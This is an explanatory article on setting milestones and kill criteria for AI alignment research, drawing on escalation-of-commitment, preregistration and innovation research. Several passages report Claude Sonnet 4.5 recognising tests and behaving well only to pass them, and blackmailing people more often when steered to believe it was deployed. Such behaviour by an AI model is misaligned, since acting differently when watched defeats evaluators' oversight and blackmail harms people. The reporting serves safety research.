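# Milestones and kill criteria set in advance for AI alignment research agendas

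## What milestones and kill criteria are

Milestones and kill criteria are results that researchers name before starting a project so they can later tell whether it is succeeding. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems reliably do what people intend, some researchers and funders use them to decide which lines of research to continue.

Nearly anything a team finds over the next year will fit the plan "We will study model internals to make AI safer." The team could instead write, "If our method does not beat a simple probe on this lie-detection task by June, we stop." (A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information, such as whether a statement is a lie, from a network's internal activity.) That plan can fail, and the team will know in June whether it has.

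A *research agenda* is a set of projects that share a claim about how they will help make AI safe. A *milestone* is a result, named in advance with a date or a budget, that would count as evidence that the agenda is working. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a milestone that by January 2027 its in-house method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) should match what all participants in its public bug bounty could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as October 6, 2026.

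A *kill criterion* is a result, or the lack of one by a stated point, that the researchers named in advance as a reason to stop or shrink the agenda. A missed milestone is a kill criterion only if the team said so beforehand. A *time-box* is a looser arrangement in which the team explores freely for a fixed period, without having to produce any particular result, and decides at the end whether to continue.

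People also set kill criteria for single projects and single methods, but failing one of these doesn't show that the whole agenda has failed. Suppose the June test shows that one method loses to a probe on one task. A probe also works on model internals, so the result doesn't count against the broader claim that studying internals helps to catch lies, and may even support it a little. A criterion for the whole agenda has to test the claim its projects share: "If by the end of 2027 no method that uses internals has caught lies that a monitor reading only the model's text misses, we move half the team to other work." Without such a criterion, an agenda can continue even after all of its projects fail, since the team can always replace a failed one with another.

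### Why alignment research gets weak feedback

Most applied research eventually faces a test, even if nobody planned one, as when patients fail to recover or customers don't buy. Much alignment research is meant for systems more capable than any that exist now, so nobody can test its methods on those systems yet. Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team make this point in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. They respond by choosing a *North Star*, a stepping-stone goal that connects a project to safe advanced AI, and then a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models whose result tracks progress toward that goal. If the North Star is that models should stop behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it.

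A milestone that relies on a stand-in measure can mislead. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, which would have appeared to meet a milestone of "under 1% by release". But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour returned at roughly 8%.

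The other weakness is that researchers can earn credit by repeatedly improving a technical measure and publishing the results, without learning whether the method helps anyone make AI safer. In 2024, Google DeepMind worked on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active components that researchers hope are meaningful. The team's own account is roughly that it found designs with lower approximation error but could not say how low the error needed to be, or what lowering it would let anyone do. This is one team's judgement in hindsight, but it is also an admission against the team's own interest, since its members had spent much of a year on the method.

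### Two kinds of research that need criteria

Training automatically sets the billions of numbers inside a neural network, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations. In its most ambitious form, it aims to reverse-engineer the network almost completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the historical aim of Anthropic's team as fully understanding a model's mechanisms by decomposing the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. Researchers test such explanations by intervening on the network. For example, if they think a pattern of activity makes a model refuse requests, they can remove the pattern and see whether the refusals stop. The two large teams, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since moved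 toward nearer-term goals. Google DeepMind's team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, and Lindsey reports a shift at Anthropic toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Working on a shorter horizon gives the teams feedback sooner, but it doesn't establish whether the original aim was reachable.

Theoretical alignment research works with definitions, conjectures, proofs and algorithms, often on networks much simpler than commercial ones. The leading example is the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its researcher Michael Winer explains the aim in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*: to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by working from its internal structure, without waiting for the catastrophe to appear in a test. If a model misbehaves once in ten million uses, testers who try 100,000 random inputs have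 only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the group reorganised its work that year around a more specific goal, to outperform random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The underlying conjecture, the *matching sampling principle* (MSP), is that estimates deduced from a network's structure can be as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Progress on a conjecture can't be measured with users or a test set, but progress on this one can be measured against random sampling, a comparison that ARC's earlier goals didn't allow.

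### Where the practice comes from

Other fields where projects are expensive and results come late developed rules like these long ago, and each settled a different part of the problem.

George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a research programme. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* still presents them as how the agency assesses every proposal. The last is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" Three others cover what a fair exam needs: how people do the thing today and where current practice falls short, how much the work will cost, and how long it will take. None of the eight covers what happens to a programme that fails its mid-term.

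In the 1980s the management scholar Robert Cooper developed Stage-Gate, a system that divides the path from idea to product launch into stages, typically five. In Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Idea to Launch System*, the company makes a "Go/Kill" decision at a gate before each stage. KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a guide from a British innovation network, gives the example of a project team that has to deliver a forecast of market growth, where the agreed criterion is compound growth of 6% or better. The project then gets money for the next stage, goes back for more work, or ends. A forecast is a weak test, particularly when the team wants the money and is tempted to inflate it. Alignment teams that are asked to show "promise" at a review face the same temptation.

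Medical researchers use statistics to decide whether to stop a clinical trial early. A trial can stop for benefit, when the treatment is clearly working, or for *futility*, when the trial is unlikely to reach its goal even if it runs to the end. One common measure is conditional power, which *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* explains as the estimated probability of a significant final result, given the trend so far. Suppose a trial is half complete and its test statistic, which must finish above 1.96 to count as significant, stands at 0.5. If the current trend holds, the standard calculation gives about a 4% chance of success. Under a protocol that sets the minimum at 10%, the recommendation would be to stop.

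According to the same guidance, a good stopping boundary should have a high probability of stopping the trial when the treatment has no effect and a low probability when it has one. Research agendas face the same two errors. A *false stop* means dropping an agenda that would have worked, and a *false continuation* means keeping one that will not. A stricter criterion reduces false continuations but increases false stops, so the right strictness depends on which error does more harm. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* explains that some rules for stopping on benefit require stronger evidence at the first analyses, when few results are in, than at later ones. The guidance says futility analysis suits mid- and late-phase trials with larger samples, so it may not suit a research idea that is three weeks old.

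Psychologists adopted advance commitment because of a different failure. During the 2010s, many published findings did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. One suspected cause was that researchers could choose a hypothesis or an analysis after seeing the data. A researcher who *preregisters* a study posts the hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis to a public, time-stamped registry before collecting any data. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan. Preregistration does not settle whether to continue the research, but it provides a record of what a team promised, which the team could otherwise misremember in good faith.

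In *Mental Models to Help You Cut Your Losses*, a Behavioral Scientist article adapted from her 2022 book *Quit*, former professional poker player Annie Duke argues that the best quitting criteria combine a state and a date. The state is an objective, measurable condition that a project has or has not reached. The date can also be a budget, so that you quit if X has not happened by the time you have spent Y. When Duke played poker, she left after losing a set amount and limited her sessions to six to eight hours. Her evidence is her own career and stories from companies, and she says the rules made her better at quitting but still "far from flawless".

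Duke also describes a test for choosing the state, which comes from Astro Teller, the head of X, a laboratory for risky inventions owned by Google's parent company. Suppose you want a monkey to juggle flaming torches on a pedestal. Anyone can build the pedestal, so finishing it is no sign that the act will work. In the terms used for research agendas, a finished pedestal has no *diagnostic power*, which is how much more likely a result is if the agenda works than if it does not. X once considered the hyperloop, a high-speed rail system, but dropped it after finding that it would have to build almost all of it before learning whether the hard parts, such as braking safely, could work. Alignment researchers often face the same structure, with the decisive test at the very end, but they cannot drop their problem as easily as X dropped the hyperloop. For them, the main difficulty in setting a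 criterion is finding an earlier test that still gives evidence about whether the hard parts will work.

### The parts of a complete criterion

A criterion that a team can act on has seven parts. Here is the June example again, filled in with invented details.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our method finds the model's own representation of lying, so a detector built on it will catch new kinds of lie |
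| Measure | Share of lies caught, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on kinds of lie absent from the training data |
| Baseline | A simple probe trained on the same data |
| Threshold | At least five percentage points better than the probe |
| Deadline or budget | June 30, or six researcher-months, whichever comes first |
| Action | Stop developing the method and move both researchers to work on probes |
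| Person who decides | A named research lead who does not work on the project |

The claim comes first so that the team knows what a failure would refute. If the row contained only "our method is useful", the team would respond to a bad result in June by looking for some other use. The *baseline* is the simplest existing method, which a new method must beat for its result to count. People are embarrassed by this comparison more often than by any other part of the row. A detector that catches 90% of lies is much less impressive if a probe trained in an afternoon catches 92%. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the technique that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, even though the field had put years of effort into more elaborate tools.

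In practice, alignment researchers' statements usually include only some of these parts. ARC once wrote that it expected to stay with similar theoretical problems until it either grew enough to branch out or became "more pessimistic about tractability". That is an honest description of how researchers change their minds, but it names no measure or date, so an outsider could never tell when the condition had been met. Winer's later account for ARC comes closer. On the problem of identifying structure in a network, he writes that good toy examples on simple models of computation would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag". He gives outcomes to look for but no deadline, and he doesn't say what ARC would do if the failure continued.

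Google DeepMind's rule for new research directions, by contrast, has a clear deadline and action but no clear threshold. The team aims to get a good signal within two weeks and to drop a direction that shows no "signs of life". What counts as a sign of life is a matter of taste, so when the time runs out, the researchers should ideally talk to someone who is not on the project.

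## Does deciding in advance improve judgement?

The case for writing criteria early depends on how people behave once they have invested in something. A researcher who has spent a year on a method, hired two people to work on it and defended it at conferences has reasons to continue that have nothing to do with whether it works. The results are rarely clear enough to settle whether it does. Suppose the lie detector catches 84% of lies and the simple probe catches 85%. The researcher can say that the probe had better training data, or that the new method won on the hardest cases. Either point may be true, but probably nobody would have looked for it if the lie detector had scored higher. By writing the criterion before the work begins, the researcher sets the training data, the test cases and the required lead while they have little to lose.

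Investment makes people want to continue, ambiguous results allow them to, and an earlier commitment removes some of the ambiguity. Psychologists and management researchers have tested each step of this argument, usually on students making decisions for imaginary companies.

### Do people stick with what they started?

The tendency to put more into a failing course of action is called *escalation of commitment*. Barry Staw demonstrated it in a 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in which business students played a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. Half of the students chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that someone else had made this choice. Within each group, half then read that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and half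 read that it had done badly. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

Students who had picked a division themselves and watched it fail gave it about $13 million of the new money. In the other three conditions, the averages were between $8 million and $9.5 million. The students who inherited a failing choice saw the same figures, so they had the same grounds for expecting a recovery. The extra $3.5 million or so seems to come from having made the original choice.

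Later researchers have had trouble replicating this result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one mixed outcome and one failure. In the failed replication, published in Economics and Business Review (2021), Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers reran the experiment in Polish with 365 people. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. The earlier attempts they list also disagree. One team found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones, and another found none in a marketing setting. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which included a preregistered replication, reported "partial support" for Staw. By contrast, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, identified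 the need to justify an earlier choice as a strong driver of escalation. But failed experiments often go unpublished, which leaves gaps in the record that a meta-analysis draws on.

The Polish replication did not ask the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, as Staw had. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it, and because writing a justification might improve people's memory of the case and make two effects hard to separate. But researchers often justify their choices in grant proposals, papers and talks. If escalation depends on having argued for a choice, the replication would have missed it.

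There is some evidence of the sunk cost effect in choices with real consequences. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work for a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Most swapped, but 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own, which leaves a good part attributable to the work they had put in.

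Social pressure also favours continuing. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people and concluded that decision makers who escalate their commitment to a course of action are both trusted and trustworthy. A research lead who drops an agenda may therefore lose the trust of staff and funders, even when dropping it is correct. A published criterion might reduce that loss, because stopping would then mean keeping a promise, though the experiments did not test this.

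Escalation of commitment is probably real, but less consistent than popular accounts suggest. A team can reasonably guard against it without assuming that every researcher who wants to continue is deceiving themselves.

### How people read ambiguous results

*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports three experiments on how people search for more information, such as sales forecasts or expert advice, about a project that is going badly. People responsible for starting the project did not look only for good news. They searched in the same way as people who were not responsible for it. One of the experiments was a larger rerun of the study that other researchers usually cited for the idea that people look only for good news.

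The difference appeared when participants judged the information they had found. In the last two of the four experiments, those responsible for the original investment rated the information in favour of reinvesting too generously, which partly explained why they invested more. A likely reason, which the paper takes from earlier research, is that people pay more attention to evidence that conflicts with their view and so find more faults in it.

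Checking unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones feels like rigour to the person doing it. When a new lie detector loses to a probe, its developers check the code for bugs and often find one, but when it wins they just write up the result. The bugs they fix are real, but all the fixes move the score in the same direction. Telling the team to consider both sides would not help much, since Schultze and colleagues' participants had already gathered evidence on both sides. Deciding beforehand how much checking each result gets, and which kinds of evidence count, would help more.

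A criterion can settle in advance only the ambiguities its writers thought of. "Five percentage points better than a probe" still leaves room to argue about which probe, and a team that later finds mislabelled examples in its test set has to make a judgement nobody planned for.

### Do stopping rules help people stop?

The study closest to a test of kill criteria is Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), which compared several ways of getting people in a business role-play to cut their losses. One of the most effective was to have them set minimum targets in advance that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy. Another was to tell them that others would judge how carefully they had decided, whatever the outcome.

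FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate this work, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. Their first experiment followed the original closely but did not reproduce the effects of accountability, so they ran a second with a stronger form of accountability. They did not test the effect of the minimum targets, which is the result most favourable to kill criteria, so the entry lists no replication of that result, failed or successful.

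In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin got less encouraging results from more experienced people. Senior executives given a failing new product showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The researchers tried five remedies. Better information did little, and so did asking the executives to commit to their own decision rule at launch. The two that worked best were committing the executives to a rule already set for them and bringing in a new person to decide. The new person worked slightly better than the rule, but neither removed the bias completely.

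These two studies had different results for self-written rules, which matters because most alignment teams that set criteria write their own. People who write their own rule may choose a lenient one or feel entitled to revise it, or executives may respond differently from business-school participants. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right, but they give a team a reason to let someone else set, or at least approve, its threshold.

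A stopping rule can even make people more likely to continue. In *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), MBA students considered a valve that had been on the market for two years and whose market share had just slipped from 25.25% to 23.75%. Some students had read that the share must be at least 25%, while others had no minimum. A second version used a weaker product with a 9.5% share and a minimum of 10%, below which the company should terminate the project. In both versions, some students had approved the launch themselves and others had taken over from someone else.

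| Share of students who continued | No stopping rule | Rule narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% minimum, approved the launch | 67% | 77% |
| 25% minimum, took over later | 35% | 69% |
| 10% minimum, approved the launch | 60% | 65% |
| 10% minimum, took over later | 25% | 56% |

The rule made little difference to students who had approved the launch, and the gaps in those rows are small enough to be chance. But it roughly doubled the share of newcomers who continued. The advantage of bringing in a newcomer mostly disappeared when the newcomer was given a threshold that the product had almost reached.

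Liang's explanation is that the rule becomes a goal in its own right. Students with a rule compared the product with the minimum and thought it looked nearly good enough, while those without one compared it with the company's original hopes and thought it looked bad. Something similar could happen to a team that wants to explain almost all of a network's behaviour but sets 50% as the minimum for continuing. If it reached 47%, the team would discuss the missing three points instead of the 53% it still couldn't explain.

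Some of the increase may also be reasonable inference. A company that sets its minimum at 25% has told its managers that 25% is acceptable, so a manager who sees 23.75% can sensibly conclude that things are not too bad. The students without a rule did not have that information. Liang also did not test what happens when a product misses its minimum by a wide margin, where one would expect a stopping rule to work best. Even so, the second version told students plainly what should happen below 10%, and 60% of them continued anyway at 9.5%. A team can learn from this to decide beforehand what it will do about a near miss, when people are most tempted to treat the rule as a target.

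All of these studies are role-plays, and few researchers have tested the remedies in an organisation with real work to do. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon did so in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation*, because most of the advice was based on studies of students in controlled settings. They found "conditional support" for separating the first decision from later ones. Together with the executives' results, this makes the evidence stronger for the last row of the June criterion, a named decision maker who does not work on the project, than for the idea that a team will obey a rule it wrote for itself.

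### What public plans change in published research

Scientific publishing provides evidence from researchers with careers at stake. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard papers in psychology. The data supported it in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

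Part of the 52-point gap may reflect which studies researchers choose to submit as registered reports, rather than dishonesty that registration prevented. They may choose the format for ideas they doubt. Of the 71 reports, 41 repeated earlier studies, and people often repeat a study because they suspect it is wrong. Half of the 30 that tested something new supported their first hypothesis, so leaving out the replications shrinks the gap only from 52 points to 46. The comparison cannot rule out that these new hypotheses were riskier than those in standard papers.

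A little arithmetic shows how far this explanation can go. Let *p* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let *power* be the chance that a study detects a true effect. With the usual 5% rate of false positives, the share of supported hypotheses should be

*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × 0.05.

If registered reports have 90% power, their 44% rate of support means that about 46% of their hypotheses were true, which is believable for research at the edge of what people know. Something besides the choice of hypotheses must have raised the rate in standard papers to 96%. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 90% power would support only 90% of them, and most psychology studies have had much less power.

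Negative results can go missing without bad faith. Some researchers fit the analysis or the hypothesis to the data, but many negative results never appear because journals reject them or because researchers, expecting rejection, do not write them up. A registered report addresses all of these problems. The researcher commits to a plan, outside reviewers check it, and the journal removes the penalty for a negative result. A research team that writes down a kill criterion has only committed to a plan, unless its managers and funders also provide outside review and remove the penalty for a negative result.

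Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan but no journal promises to publish the result, seems to do much less. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies tended to have larger samples and more often included a calculation of statistical power, but the researchers did not find a lower share of positive results among them. Writing the plan may have led people to design better studies without making them, or their journals, more willing to publish negative results.

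People also depart from their plans without mentioning it. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science* with their posted plans. Only two followed the plan completely. In one more, the authors disclosed every change, and in nine they disclosed none. Many of the changes concerned sample size, the rules for excluding participants or the statistical analysis. Some changes were probably improvements, since a plan can prove unworkable, but a reader who trusted the preregistration badge would not have known about the undisclosed ones.

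A similar pattern appears in medicine, where changing a trial's main measure of success after the fact is called *outcome switching*. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found differences between the registered and published primary outcomes in 46 of 147 properly registered trials. They could determine the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant finding. Ben Goldacre and colleagues later checked 67 trials as they were published in five leading medical journals. They found enough unexplained differences in 58 to send a correction letter, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Registration made it possible to detect the switches but did not prevent them, and readers were often not told about the switches that were detected.

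Machine learning has less experience with these practices. In 2020, the organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, reviewed proposals before the experiments were run. Jake Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, offered a short template for stating modelling choices in advance and tried it with machine-learning researchers. They were worried about researchers making choices after seeing the test data or accidentally reusing it. Their study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much the template improves results.

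Advance registration is also harder to verify in this field than in medicine. A trial cannot produce data before the first patient enrols, so a registration dated before then shows that the plan came first. A machine-learning researcher can run an experiment overnight, see that it works, and register it in the morning as a prediction. For quick experiments on public models, a timestamp is therefore weak evidence that the prediction came before the result. It is stronger evidence if someone else holds the test data or the prediction is about a model that does not exist yet.

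### From single decisions to whole agendas

No published study has tested whether setting criteria in advance improves decisions about alignment research agendas. All the evidence is by analogy, and some of the analogies are poor.

The escalation experiments measure whether people persist, not whether they decide well. Schultze and colleagues point out that the correct amount of reinvestment is usually unknown, so experimenters compare people who made the first decision with people who did not. A remedy counts as a success if it makes people invest less in a project that looks bad, so a rule that made researchers abandon every slow project would do very well. It would prevent false continuations, and the experiment would not count the false stops. This gap is serious for exploratory work, particularly because some evidence suggests that tolerating early failure helps innovation.

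The decisions are also much simpler than those an alignment team faces. An MBA student with a failing valve has one product and one market share to consider. An agenda for catching deceptive models from their internals might depend on models representing deception in a consistent way, on a method being able to find that representation, and on the method still working on more capable models. A registered report tests one such claim at a time and ends when the researchers report the result. The agenda goes on for years. In that time the team learns things that should change the plan, and its measures can stop meaning what they meant at the start, as the misalignment rate did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a commitment is too binding, the team would have to keep to a threshold even after the measure had stopped being informative.

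The experiments may understate the problem in one respect. Students who spend half an hour on an imaginary company, with $10 million of pretend money, have little at stake. A researcher may have built a career on an agenda and may sincerely believe that people's lives depend on it, which makes it harder to give up. It is an open question whether a written criterion can counteract such a belief.

A funder could test whether deciding in advance improves judgement by asking a random half of its grantees to write kill criteria at the start. Outside experts would later judge every team's decisions to continue or stop, without knowing which teams had written criteria. But the funder would have perhaps only a few dozen agendas to compare, and the experts would still have to decide which of the abandoned ones would have worked.

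## When exploratory research is too early for criteria

A criterion needs a measure, and at the start of a project researchers may not know what to measure. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests by wondering what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed people more often. The researchers could see at once that this result was worth pursuing, but they could hardly have put it in a plan, because they did not know to expect it.

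Critics of advance criteria think much good research starts as exploration. If they are right, a team that has to set a threshold on the first day will often drop ideas that would have worked.

### The case for waiting

Researchers often learn what to measure by doing the research. In the Sonnet 4.5 project, an obvious early criterion would have been getting the model to stop mentioning that it was in a test. Several ways of altering the model's internal activity eliminated those mentions completely but did not lead to blackmail. A team with that criterion would have met it and perhaps stopped there. A target of more blackmail would have been worse, since researchers can make a model behave badly in many ways that have nothing to do with tests. Lindsey's team had to keep experimenting to find out which results were meaningful.

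Early thresholds also favour safe projects. Suppose a team can choose between a project with a 90% chance of a small improvement within six months and one with a 5% chance of solving the whole problem in three years, with nothing to show before then. If the solution is worth 100 times as much as the small improvement, the risky project is worth more than five times as much on average. But a funder who stops every project without a measurable improvement at six months will always stop the risky one. Researchers who know this will not propose risky projects, so the funder may never find out what it missed because of the rule.

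New ideas also tend to do worse at first than rivals that people have spent years improving. Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth moves around the Sun, which implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers could not find the shift because the stars were much further away than they thought. Friedrich Bessel finally measured it in 1838. A kill criterion that allowed 50 years for this test would have ended work on the theory before Kepler and Newton improved it.

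*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a similar argument to alignment. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but others judge their methods against "black-box" methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs and don't require that work. The essay argues that the research that survives this comparison is not necessarily the research that produced understanding.

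The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when scientists should give up on a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his "methodology of scientific research programmes" as a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of separating science from non-science. For Lakatos, a programme's supporters protect its core assumptions and adjust the others. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Lakatos thought a young programme deserved some protection from its stronger rivals while its supporters developed it.

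Paul Feyerabend asked how long a new theory should be protected from rejection. Lakatos and Musgrave published his challenge in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), alongside Lakatos's own essay. Feyerabend argued that if it is a mistake to reject a new theory because it might improve, it is also a mistake to reject one in decline, because it might recover. The same objection applies to rejecting a theory at any deadline. Lakatos conceded that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, but only if they admitted its poor record. He added that journals and funders could reasonably refuse to support it.

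Feyerabend was right that no deadline can prove an idea hopeless. But his argument applies equally to every abandoned idea, so it doesn't help a funder choose which ideas to keep supporting. To stop funding an agenda, a funder only has to judge that the money would probably do more good elsewhere. The early Copernicans needed little money, but an agenda with twenty researchers keeps them from trying other approaches to the same problem.

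### What happens when early failure costs nothing

Economists have studied how to pay people to try new methods. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who either succeeds or fails in each of two periods. A familiar method succeeds with a known probability *p*. A new method has a lower expected probability of success at first, *q*, but if it succeeds once, the worker raises that estimate to *s*, which is higher than *p*.

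A worker who explores tries the new method in the first period, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the familiar one if it fails. The expected number of successes is

*q* + *qs* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

A worker who uses the familiar method twice can expect 2*p* successes, so exploring is better when

*q* > *p* / (1 + *s* − *p*).

A worker with two periods can use a familiar method that works half the time or try a new one. If one success would raise the estimate for the new method to 75%, it is worth trying first as long as its initial chance of success is above 40%. The worker accepts a lower chance of success in the first period in exchange for information that may improve the second. The information is more valuable when there are more periods left to use it, so with ten periods the new method is worth trying even if its initial chance is only about 15%.

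This strategy includes a strict kill criterion, since the worker drops the new method after one failure. Manso's pay scheme protects the worker from the consequences of that failure, but the worker still drops the method. The scheme pays nothing for an early success, because the familiar method is more likely to produce one. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. An early failure is sometimes stronger evidence that the worker tried something new than two successes in a row. If the new method is also burdensome enough for the worker, the best contract pays for the early failure.

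In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages workers from doing nothing, but it also pushes them towards the familiar method. Which effect matters more depends on how much effort the new method takes. Prompt feedback is essential for exploration, because a worker who doesn't know that the new method failed cannot switch away from it. An exploring team should therefore test its ideas often, without putting anyone's job at risk over an early result.

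People may avoid failure even when their employer asks for it. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to try out new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, the rate was only 10%. The team's leader said they were trying to win acceptance within the bank, which too many failures would have prevented. The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%.

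Ederer and Manso tested these ideas in a laboratory with 379 participants (*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, 2013). In the main experiment, each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was near a school, but customers there wanted a very different drink, so anyone who moved the stand was likely to lose money at first.

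The researchers randomly assigned participants to different payment schemes. In the table, "rounds spent exploring" means the share of the first ten rounds in which they sold somewhere other than the business district.

| Payment scheme | Rounds spent exploring | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds only | 82% | 80% |
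| Last ten rounds only, but the game ends early if profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with compensation if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

The contract that ignored early profits did best, and adding a threat to end the game removed most of its advantage. Paying people whose game ended early restored part of it. The location figures in the last two rows leave out those people. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's choices at round ten, the threat still had a clear effect, but the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically significant.

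The threshold in this experiment was 800 francs (the game's currency) over the first ten rounds. Ederer and Manso point out that the harm depended crucially on their choosing a threshold that people could reach without exploring. The safest way to reach it was to follow the old manager's letter. A research team has the same incentive if its criterion is a modest improvement on a standard score that it can get by tuning an existing method. A criterion such as "test the detector on three kinds of lie that nobody has tried" would at least require the team to explore.

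People on a fixed wage could also explore without losing pay, but they did worse than people on the exploration contract, who knew that the second half would count. Only 55% of the fixed-wage group kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the exploration group. Early freedom seems to have helped most when people also expected to need what they learned.

The exploration contract may have hinted that the experimenters wanted exploration, since it didn't count people's early profits. To address this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 people both the profit-sharing and the exploration contract before a die roll decided which one each person would get. Among those who got the exploration contract, 69% still ended at the best location. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had designed the game so that exploration would be worthwhile. The experiment shows how contracts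 affect people's willingness to explore, but not how often exploration is worthwhile in a field where most new ideas fail.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) also provides evidence from biologists and medical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder. HHMI supports people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and lets them change direction when an idea fails. The usual grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a particular project over a shorter period, and renewal depends heavily on the project's results.

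The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. The researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. The increases in both highly cited papers and failures are what one would expect if the scientists were taking more risks.

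Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." The study supports this less firmly than the lemonade experiment does, because HHMI did not choose scientists at random. Its selectors may have recognised people who were about to do exceptional work, and no weighting can fully correct for that. HHMI support also brought money and prestige, so the longer horizon may explain only part of the difference.

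HHMI still reviewed its scientists at the end of each five-year term and stopped supporting some of them. Those scientists received about two years of reduced funding so that they could find other support without closing their laboratories. Like the best contract in the lemonade experiment, HHMI's approach delayed evaluation and softened the consequences of failure.

### Curiosity at Anthropic and elsewhere

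Google DeepMind's interpretability team divides its work into focused and exploratory projects. In a focused project, the researchers start with a claim about how the work will make AI safer, turn it into a North Star and a proxy task, then try to solve the task. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity, then look for a task that can test their findings.

Focused projects can still involve a lot of trial and error. In a project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. Their proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example had such a cue, and to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by removing the activity associated with the unwanted concept during training. They changed datasets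 along the way but kept the same overall task. A kill criterion would have made sense from the start, because they knew what success would look like.

Lindsey prefers exploratory research. As Google DeepMind describes his approach, his five-person team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries many techniques until it works out what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

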